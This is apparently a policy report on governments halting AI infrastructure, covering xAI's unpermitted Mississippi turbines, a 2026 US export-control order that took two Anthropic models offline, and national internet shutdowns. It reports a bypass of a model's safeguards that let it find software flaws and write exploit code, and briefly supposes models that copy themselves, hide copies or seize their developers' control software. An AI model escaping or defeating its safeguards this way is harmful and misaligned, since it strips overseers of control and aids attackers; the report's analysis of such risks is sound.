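xAI started up Colossus 1, its first Memphis data center, in 2024 using gas turbines without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes the turbines, counted at least 35 at the Colossus site, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). People in Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, fought the pollution. In July 2025 Shelby County, which includes Memphis, gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The company had been generating power for about a year by then, and the county legalized part of what it was doing instead of stopping it.

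For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles from Boxtown. It installed the first 27 between August and December 2025, according to the NAACP's later lawsuit, *Complaint* (2026). The location made a different regulator responsible for permits. Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile", according to Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). In March 2026 Mississippi granted a permit for 41 permanent turbines, but the temporary ones kept running without permits.

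The NAACP sued on April 14. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continued. xAI kept adding turbines and had 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, and 69 by October. Mississippi lets temporary turbines operate for up to 12 months, but it gave some of them five more months because the permanent ones were late. The company plans to remove all 69 by July 2027, almost two years after the first ones arrived.

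### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires a permit before anyone builds a major stationary source of pollution. In Southaven, that means a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. To get the permit, the owner must install the best available controls, show that the plant will not push pollution above federal limits and let the public comment. Vehicles and other mobile sources do not need this kind of permit.

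The NAACP calculated that the first 27 turbines could emit over 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the threshold. By October its lawyers estimated that the larger plant could emit more than 5,000 tons, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Both figures are estimates rather than measurements, but the permit rule depends on potential emissions.

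xAI says the turbines are exempt because they sit on trailers and will leave. It can also point out that Mississippi's regulator agreed with this before the NAACP went to court, so the company did not simply ignore the state. Its lawyers added that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Clean Air Act and that lawsuits of this kind by community groups are unconstitutional. Shutting down the turbines would also harm its customers, the company argued. Its court papers warned that AI services would be "significantly disrupted", according to a report carried by Webull.

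The NAACP responds that putting a machine on wheels does not make it a vehicle. It told the court that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The complaint also cites a federal emissions rule that treats a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

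The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees state regulators, seems to have weakened xAI's position early in 2026 by ruling that turbines like xAI's need permits. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* describes drone footage of the turbines running nearly two weeks later. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, xAI could no longer safely rely on the state's opinion, but the EPA did not enforce its ruling.

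On October 30, Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi refused to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's air pollution plan, that the NAACP may sue and that such lawsuits are constitutional. Her decision removed xAI's main defense but did not settle whether the company broke the law.

### What the penalties would cost xAI

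The NAACP wants xAI to pay up to $124,426 for each day of violation. If the court counted one violation a day for a year, xAI would owe up to about $45 million. That is about a week's revenue for a new 100-megawatt AI data center, at the rate the Carnegie researchers estimated. If the court counted three violations a day, the penalty would be about three weeks' revenue.

A company that expected only fines might therefore decide to run the turbines and pay. The injunction would hurt xAI more than a fine, because it would stop the turbines until the company had permits and pollution controls. It falls between a fine and disconnecting the facility on the ladder of measures, because the court would cut off one source of power without ordering the data center to close.

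### Taxes, jobs and electricity bills

Memphis has a direct financial interest in xAI. An ordinance sends a quarter of the city's tax revenue from the company to neighborhoods near its facilities. This gives residents some compensation for the pollution they breathe, but it also makes them depend on the company that causes it. A temporary shutdown might not cost them much, since property taxes still apply to idle machines, as in Loudoun County.

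Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has described much larger gains. In a letter the Justice Department submitted to the court, he said xAI's $20 billion investment in Mississippi data centers would create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). He had earlier called it the largest economic development project in the state's history. The jobs figure is a forecast, and if it includes construction workers, many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

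His point about electricity rates is stronger. Voters elsewhere had turned against data centers largely because of their electricity bills, and a company that generates its own power puts less pressure on other customers' bills. But the turbines shift part of the burden to people living nearby, who get the pollution and noise. Some of them live in Tennessee, and Mississippi's regulator has little political reason to count the harm to them. The state therefore weighs only part of H, the harm in the decision rule, against a large local gain.

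As with the Vantage data center in Loudoun, a utility cannot shut off power that the site generates itself. But xAI's turbines also gave the neighbors a claim under air pollution law, which xAI probably did not want. The neighbors would not have had that claim against a data center running entirely on grid power.

### The Justice Department's filing

On June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then have the whole case dismissed permanently (*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). The department argued that the NAACP was threatening national, economic and energy security by trying to shut off power for AI that supports military operations.

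Their main evidence was a sworn declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's AI model, "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only four proprietary models that could support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on both secret and top-secret networks. The military uses a special version, Grok Gov Model, which he said had features that no other leading model offered. He said it had helped US forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

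Stanley then linked the turbines to future operations, writing that many of the military's tools would suffer severely if a shortage of energy or spare computing capacity prevented it from deploying, refining and upgrading Grok. The department also cited presidential orders on expanding energy supply and maintaining American dominance in AI, and the letter from Reeves, who predicted "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy.

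The passages the department quoted do not establish that losing the turbines would stop the military from using Grok, because they omit how much of that work runs at Colossus 2 and whether xAI could move it to other machines. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so xAI could perhaps have kept serving the military while delaying its next model. The declaration also implies that two other models could work on the same classified networks, although replacing a model during a war would take time. Stanley therefore makes a stronger case that losing the turbines would slow Grok's improvement than that it would immediately cut off the military's access.

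The government did not want the judge to assess its reasons for opposing the lawsuit. It argued that they "do not dictate" whether the court should dismiss the case, because deciding when to enforce federal law is the president's job. The government claimed that its right under the Clean Air Act to join a citizen's lawsuit at any time includes the right to end it. It also objected to private groups seeking penalties that go to the US Treasury when the government does not want the money. On this theory, a future administration could block a similar lawsuit against any data center without showing that the military needed the facility.

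Ann Carlson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the claim "particularly audacious" and told the Associated Press (via WSOC-TV) that the department was saying it could dismiss a lawsuit "on any ground and all grounds". *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (Coleman, 2026), a legal analysis of the motion, presents the dispute as an example of how security claims are changing decisions about energy permits.

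The administration did not object to every interruption of AI. Three days before the filing, the Commerce Department had ordered two Anthropic models offline. In that case the executive branch itself had decided that a danger justified the disruption, whereas in Mississippi a private group was asking a judge to decide.

### The court's answer

Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the lawsuit but not end it. She wrote that Congress had meant to let people sue even when federal and state officials declined to enforce the law. The government can block a citizen's lawsuit by bringing its own case against the polluter and pursuing it diligently, but the EPA had not done so. Brown also held that the national security argument was irrelevant to the motion, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

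The government had already appealed in September, before Brown issued a written decision, and asked the appeals court to pause the case. xAI told the appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting. The appeals court refused to pause the case. On October 23 the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in Brown's court, asking her to declare that the lawsuit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States".

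Brown had apparently not ruled by early November, six months after the NAACP asked for an injunction. The military argument could matter much more in that decision, because a judge must consider whom an injunction would hurt and whether it would serve the public. The NAACP (2026) argued in its brief that the balance of harms clearly favored the people breathing the pollution. If Brown believed a sudden loss of power would endanger military operations, she could decide that xAI probably broke the law and still leave some turbines on, or give the company time to replace them.

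### How each level of government responded

| Part of government | What it stood to gain from xAI | What it did about the turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis and Shelby County | Tax revenue, partly reserved for nearby neighborhoods | The county permitted 15 after xAI had already run turbines without a permit |
| Mississippi | A $20 billion investment and the jobs it promised | Required no permits for the temporary turbines and gave some extra time |
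| US executive branch | AI for military operations | Brought no enforcement case and tried to end the NAACP's |
| Federal district court | Nothing directly | Let the lawsuit continue but has not ordered the turbines to stop |

Every part of government that expected to benefit from xAI let the turbines run, and only a court with no stake in xAI's success has resisted the company so far. That fits the theory of business dependence, though not perfectly. Mississippi's officials may have sincerely believed that a trailer-mounted turbine is mobile, and a regulator might have read the rule the same way for a less important company. The state also had an alternative to a shutdown, since the permitted turbines were supposed to replace the temporary ones.

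The federal government's behavior fits Block's account less well. He expected a major war to weaken business's influence over the state, but the war with Iran gave officials a reason to protect one company, because the military was using its product. A government that is itself a customer has this reason even if it does not fear that investors will leave, since a shutdown would harm its own operations.

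Uncertainty cannot explain the lack of action, because the turbines were already known to be running and emitting pollution. Meyer (2026), in *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution*, writes that the Justice Department did not dispute that xAI was running 59 turbines without permits in June. Meyer works for the plaintiffs' lawyers, but the department's filing is consistent with this account, since it relies on the state's view that no permits were necessary, not on any claim that xAI had them. Officials may therefore not act even on clear evidence that a facility is causing harm if they disagree about the law or value the facility highly.

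### Slow pollution and sudden danger

Air pollution is a familiar danger, and the law on it is well developed. Regulators have numerical limits to enforce, engineers know how to control emissions, and ordinary people can sue when officials do nothing. Someone who feared that the model running inside Colossus 2 was out of control would have no comparable permit rule to invoke and would find the danger much harder to prove from outside. A lawsuit would also be too slow to stop a model that could copy itself within minutes, since a request for an injunction can wait six months.

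But the slow pace of the harm also made delay easier to defend. Pollution can worsen asthma and heart disease, and each additional month of exposure matters to the people nearby, but one more month would not cause a national catastrophe. Officials who tolerated the turbines might act very differently if they believed an AI system was about to kill thousands of people. The Pentagon might want to quickly take a malfunctioning model offline if the model was helping to choose targets, because American forces could be among the first to suffer from its mistakes.

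## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, three days before the Justice Department went to court to protect xAI's turbines, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both from all customers that night. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. On the ladder of measures, the order was a suspension of an AI service, one step below disconnecting a facility.

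### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive work.

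On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was worried about AI-powered attacks on banks. A source in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

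Senior officials, including Bessent and the White House chief of staff, met on Friday morning and then asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company argued against doing so. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time it received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to get government approval before giving access to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

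The directive restricted foreigners, but Americans lost access too. US officials treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export (a "deemed export"), even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered immigrants, visitors and some of Anthropic's engineers. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. A company that verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans.

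Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On June 26, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a limited group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after it went offline. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged reopening.

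Anthropic made concessions to get the models back online. It trained a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, and it promised the government earlier access to future models, staff for joint research, and computing power for testing. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the returned model worse than the original.

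### Conflicting accounts of the calls

Both sides told reporters what happened on June 12, mostly anonymously, and they disagree about how much warning Anthropic had.

| Disputed point | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company | The first call came at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes |
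| Dario Amodei, the chief executive | He was at a wellness retreat and hard to reach | There was no retreat, and he was soon on the phone |
| The flaw | Amodei refused to fix it | The company never refused and received no details |
| The original release | Anthropic knew that someone might bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway | The government had tested the model and approved its release |

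A White House official called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours", according to Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The two accounts could both be partly true. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. He then took part in three calls. The directive arrived more than five hours after the first request, so the two sides were in contact for hours even if the first demand came with a 90-minute deadline.

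By either account, Anthropic had less than a day to answer a national security claim, while the NAACP had by then waited more than a month for a ruling on xAI's turbines.

### What the government knew

Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials had the National Security Agency review the findings and believed they had "proof", according to Cai and Haslett. The government has not published its analysis, and its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the technique to cause harm.

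Anthropic mainly objected that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could write the same demonstration. Officials described a much more serious problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities.

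The available evidence favors Anthropic on this point. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the response was far out of proportion to it. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's AI testing center judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. But the NSA may have had information that outsiders lacked.

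Officials may have had a second reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. How officials came to suspect this is unclear, and Anthropic says officials never raised it in their talks about the flaw.

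In the decision rule, this is mostly a dispute about s, the share of the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that the suspension cost $500 million and a major cyberattack would do $50 billion of damage. If withdrawing the models would prevent half of that damage, the government should act once an attack is more than 2% likely. If attackers could get nearly the same help from other models, so that withdrawal would prevent only 1% of the damage, the threshold would be 100%. Officials who accepted Anthropic's test results would therefore have had almost no case for the order, even if they thought an attack was likely.

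Some observers thought Anthropic should have withdrawn the model anyway. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* concluded that the supposed bypass was trivial, but argued that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline for good reason and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* was also open to the view that the model was dangerous enough to need a cautious release. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law setting out a fair and transparent process. It warned that if officials recalled every company's models over similarly narrow flaws, all new releases would stop, because no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

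Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that Congress had not designed for models people use over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A company with more time or less at stake might have challenged the order in court.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5, since the model had been out for only three days. Axios reported in *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* that developers' automated work stopped halfway through and that companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. A British member of parliament said that hospitals and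 researchers had been using it. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost, but its accounts put an upper limit on the loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. This implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, when the suspension began. Revenue was therefore $127 million to $183 million a day, depending on which quarter's average better fits late June. Losing every sale for 19 days would have cost $2.4 billion to $3.5 billion.

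The actual loss was probably a small part of that. Most of Anthropic's products stayed on sale, and it had planned to include Fable 5 in several subscriptions at no extra charge until June 22. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the models were expensive to run and that the government had in effect cut short a period when Anthropic was subsidizing them. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that revenue for the first half of 2026 was still $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

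Investors worried more about a repeat. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. A contract that let traders bet on its future share price fell by 3.7%, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, but the open bets came to only $8.6 million, too little to indicate much about what large investors thought. The forecasting firm FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after a share sale was about $627 billion during the ban and rose toward $720 billion once the government lifted it, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the drop in the pessimistic estimate reversed when the models returned, and that the rest reflected the chance of another order.

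Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company went ahead with its filing in October. Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid had warned in June that businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Axios added that the industry's enormous investment can pay off only if the government does not keep cutting off access to the best models. Block described this loss of business confidence, but a single suspension of less than three weeks does not seem to have caused much of it.

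Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the order by comparing AI to electricity and saying that others can unplug infrastructure they control, Nolan reports. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a wake-up call. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research group, thought that such cutoffs give a big advantage to open models, which customers can run on their own machines and which no government can withdraw. Many of the best open models are Chinese. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might turn to domestic models, but that Europe had no real answer.

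### Why a government that wanted to win acted so fast

Worry about China probably helped persuade officials to act. If a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, it could have used the model for hacking or trained a copy on its answers, so leaving the model online might have reduced the United States' lead. Officials may therefore have thought that R, the decision rule's term for the loss to rivals from acting, was small or even negative. They would not usually have this reason to shut down an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, because doing so would reduce US capability without denying China anything.

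The danger was also a kind that security agencies understand. The NSA could check a claim about software flaws within a day, and officials had been discussing Mythos since Anthropic first showed it to selected companies in April. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The decision looks less sudden given that officials had spent weeks thinking about the model before Jassy's warning gave them a specific reason to act. A sign of lost control, such as a model hiding copies of itself, would be harder to check quickly and easier for a company to explain away.

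The order was less disruptive for the government because it had substitutes for Anthropic's models. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using them, and on June 15 the Defense Department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off them, according to Roytburg. On the same day, the Justice Department told a court in Mississippi that the military could not do without Grok. The administration restricted a company that the military was leaving and defended one that the military relied on, although the cases also differed in that one was about hacking and the other about air pollution. Federal agencies were also among the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

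The order was also easy to reverse, because the models' files were intact and restoring them took a letter from Lutnick and a software update. This reduced the harm a false alarm could do, though officials could not be sure the dispute would end soon. One former administration official told Fox Business that the controls might be hard to remove if Anthropic kept dismissing the government's concerns.

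No local government had a reason to object. The chips that had run Fable 5 could run other models, and the buildings stayed open. A county that taxes servers, as Loudoun does, collects the same amount whichever models they run. Amazon, the hyperscaler with the most to lose, didn't try to prevent the order, since it had raised the alarm. Linthicum suggested that Amazon had a commercial motive, because it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Large AI companies may not always defend each other against the government.

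### The quarrel with Anthropic

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never given an American business, and Anthropic sued. Relations improved in April, then worsened again after Anthropic gave Mythos to organizations beyond the 111 that the government had approved. One was a foreign telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it promptly cut off that company's access when the government asked.

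This history affected how officials talked about the company. One complained, "They screwed us", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and a source close to the administration's thinking said a change of attitude might resolve the dispute even if the safeguards stayed imperfect. Trump's adviser David Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut that denial the next day when he posted that every passing day showed he had been right to remove Anthropic from his department.

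OpenAI's experience suggests that hostility was not the whole explanation. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June. Yet the government asked it to delay its next model, GPT-5.6, over similar security concerns. OpenAI complied under protest, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It began a limited preview on June 26 and released the model widely about two weeks later. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview as government-mandated, but Perez finds that it rested on voluntary agreements.

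| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status when the government intervened | Already on sale or in use by trusted partners | Not yet released |
| Method | Export-control directive | Request under voluntary agreements |
| Company's response | Objected, then obeyed | Objected, but agreed |
| Wide release | July 1 | About July 9 |

The administration therefore seems to have been willing to hold back any model it thought could be used for serious hacking, whoever made it. An official had already told Axios that every model at Mythos's level would need to go through the government first. Hostility may explain the short deadline and the use of a legal order better than it explains the decision to intervene. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had no customers to cut off and would lose less by agreeing to a delay. Officials say they would have accepted a voluntary withdrawal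 from Anthropic as well.

### From a suspended service to a disconnected facility

The order makes it more believable that the US government would suspend a dangerous AI service within a day or two, on evidence that many experts find weak. Shutting down a facility is different, partly because of who would have to do it. On June 12, Lutnick sent a letter, and Anthropic, which was about to offer its shares to the public, switched off its own models. As in the Abu Dhabi example, a letter would have accomplished little if the model had taken over the software that Anthropic used to control it, because someone would then have had to cut the power on site.

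Suspending the service is also more effective than disconnecting a data center when the developer still controls the model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 on its own platforms and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The directive removed it from all of them at once, whereas disconnecting one data center would have left it running in others and interrupted unrelated customers. A government that follows the decision rule should therefore suspend the service first, and take the much more disruptive step of disconnecting a data center only if it has reason to believe the suspension has failed.

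An export-control order also governs only who may have access to a model, so American employees could apparently have kept running Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside Anthropic during the 19 days. The order was enough to keep the models away from foreign hackers, but it would not have stopped a model that became dangerous during internal use, before any customer had seen it. Members of Congress have since proposed giving the government explicit shutdown powers.

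The episode also changed what the government is likely to know next time. Anthropic's promise of earlier testing should let officials examine a new model themselves before it spreads and rely less on the developer's account. But the government learned of this flaw because another company reported it, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with officials. A developer that noticed its own model resisting control would have to consider that telling the government might take its best product off the market by the same evening.

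## National internet shutdowns: governments that accept large losses

The June order kept two of Anthropic's models offline for 19 days. In the same year, Iran's government cut most of its people off from the global internet for 88 days, at a cost of about $40 million a day. An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of online access, usually by a government. It can be a complete blackout, a block on particular apps, or throttling, which slows connections until most websites stop working. Shutdowns interrupt infrastructure that a country's economy already uses, unlike refusals of new data centers.

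### Counts and stated reasons

*Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Rosson and Anthonio write for Access Now, a digital rights group that opposes all shutdowns. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11. The table shows four of the triggers. Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns.

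| Trigger | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns, citing national security or public safety. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* finds that governments increasingly cut access in advance, citing security even when there was no protest, election or exam. They seem to need little evidence to do this. Top10VPN opposes shutdowns and reviews virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks.

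Iraq disrupted the internet nationwide 36 times in 2025 to prevent cheating in exams. Exam shutdowns usually last only a few hours, and Top10VPN puts their worldwide cost at just over $140 million, less than 1% of its total for all shutdowns. Governments will evidently accept small losses for minor reasons, even when their hold on power is not at stake. The long and expensive shutdowns mostly have to do with war, unrest or control of information.

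### Estimating the cost

Top10VPN estimates that shutdowns cost the world $19.7 billion in 2025, including $11.9 billion in Russia. It uses a calculator made by NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access. The basic method is to multiply the daily value of the internet-dependent part of the affected region's economy by the length of the shutdown.

ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) makes a simple estimate of Iran's losses. The country's annual output was $371.2 billion, or about $1.017 billion a day. Officials put the digital economy at about 4% of output, or $40.7 million a day. Over 88 days, the loss would be about $3.6 billion, or 1% of a year's output. If the government had cut off only a region with a quarter of the country's digital business, the estimate would fall to about $10 million a day.

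Other estimates for Iran vary widely. In January, Communications Minister Sattar Hashemi put the loss at 50 trillion rials a day. ASL19 converts this to between $32 million and $38 million, while Baghishov's *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts* (2026) converts it to $50 million. In April, Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, gave the chamber's members a higher figure that included indirect losses. Fox News' *Iran has repeatedly proved itself 'untrustworthy' in negotiations* reports Top10VPN's estimate, and bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion* (2026) reports the Iran Blockchain Association's. The lowest figure comes from a ministry report covered by the Financial Tribune.

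| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Communications minister | Digital economy and side effects, January | $32 million to $50 million |
| Top10VPN | Result of the NetBlocks calculator, January | $37 million |
| Kolahi | Direct losses, April | $30 million to $40 million |
| Kolahi | Direct and indirect losses, April | $70 million to $80 million |
| Iran Blockchain Association | Digital economy, about 70 days to mid-May | $24 million to $55 million |
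| Ministry report | Digital businesses only, during the war | $2.2 million |

Several of these figures are close to $40 million, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ASL19 and the NetBlocks calculator both start from the digital share of the economy.

Such estimates can be too high because some digital business continues or is only postponed. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the Internet Protection Society, a Russian group, calculated that outages in Moscow would cost 9.6 billion rubles ($120 million) a day, but put the actual losses at 1 billion rubles because the outages were intermittent. In Iran, a national network kept some domestic services running. The war and an American blockade of Iranian ports would also have reduced online sales even if the internet had stayed on.

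The estimates can also be too low. Advertisers, shops and exporters may be counted as part of the ordinary economy even though they rely on the internet for orders and payments. An economist told DW that the disruption affected about 70% of all Iranian businesses in some way. A daily figure also omits firms that never reopen, skilled workers who emigrate and investors who stay away. The calculator's data may be out of date too, since the latest update listed on NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* is from November 2021 and uses 2020 figures.

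The Internet Society (2025), a nonprofit that promotes internet access, uses a statistical method instead. Governments tend to shut down the internet when a country is already in trouble, so a simple comparison would count damage from the unrest as damage from the shutdown. The society's model first predicts shutdowns from elections, conflicts and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how the predicted shutdowns affect output. In its worked example, ten days of shutdown in India cause a loss of $83 million. If the whole country had been offline and 4% of its output had stopped, the simple method would give about $11 billion, more than 130 times as much. Part of the gap probably arises because many of the shutdowns in the model's data affected only one region. Even so, a gap this large is a reason to treat every figure here as a rough guide.

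### Iran's 88 days

Protests spread across Iran in late December 2025. The government cut off the internet on January 8. Measurements in the Internet Society's *Blackout in Iran* show connections failing from about 8 p.m. in Tehran. Security forces killed thousands of people and detained tens of thousands, according to the Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Rosson and Anthonio call the blackout a clear effort to hide the abuses.

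That shutdown lasted about 20 days. Access was still recovering when the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, and the government imposed a complete blackout, which it called a military necessity. The blackout lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi (2026) in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*. The government restored access in late May, when the threat was receding and negotiators seemed close to a lasting truce, rather than when the losses reached some limit.

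Ordinary Iranians bore most of the cost. Hashemi has said that about 10 million people have jobs that depend on the internet. The economist who spoke to DW estimated that online businesses lost 50% to 90% of their revenue. At times people in Tehran paid around $7.50 for one gigabyte of data, whereas 30 gigabytes had previously cost about $2.25. But senior officials had special SIM cards that connected them to the global internet.

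Business complaints did have some effect, and the government reduced its losses without ending the shutdown. Kolahi told the chamber that the country was inflicting losses on itself equal to the price of four large bridges every day. In April state-backed telecommunications companies began to offer selected firms a service called "Pro Internet", and the chamber confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. Officials had planned the service after meeting digital business groups about the January shutdown. According to ASL19, the aim was to keep vital economic services from collapsing while retaining control of information.

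Russia has used exemptions in a similar way. A shutdown of nearly three weeks in Moscow in early 2026 cost businesses up to 1 billion rubles a day and hit couriers, taxis and shops hardest, according to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026). The government keeps a "whitelist" of services that work when it restricts mobile internet. Officials introduced it as an emergency measure against drones, but it has since become routine, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*. Exemptions make restrictions less costly and therefore easier to prolong.

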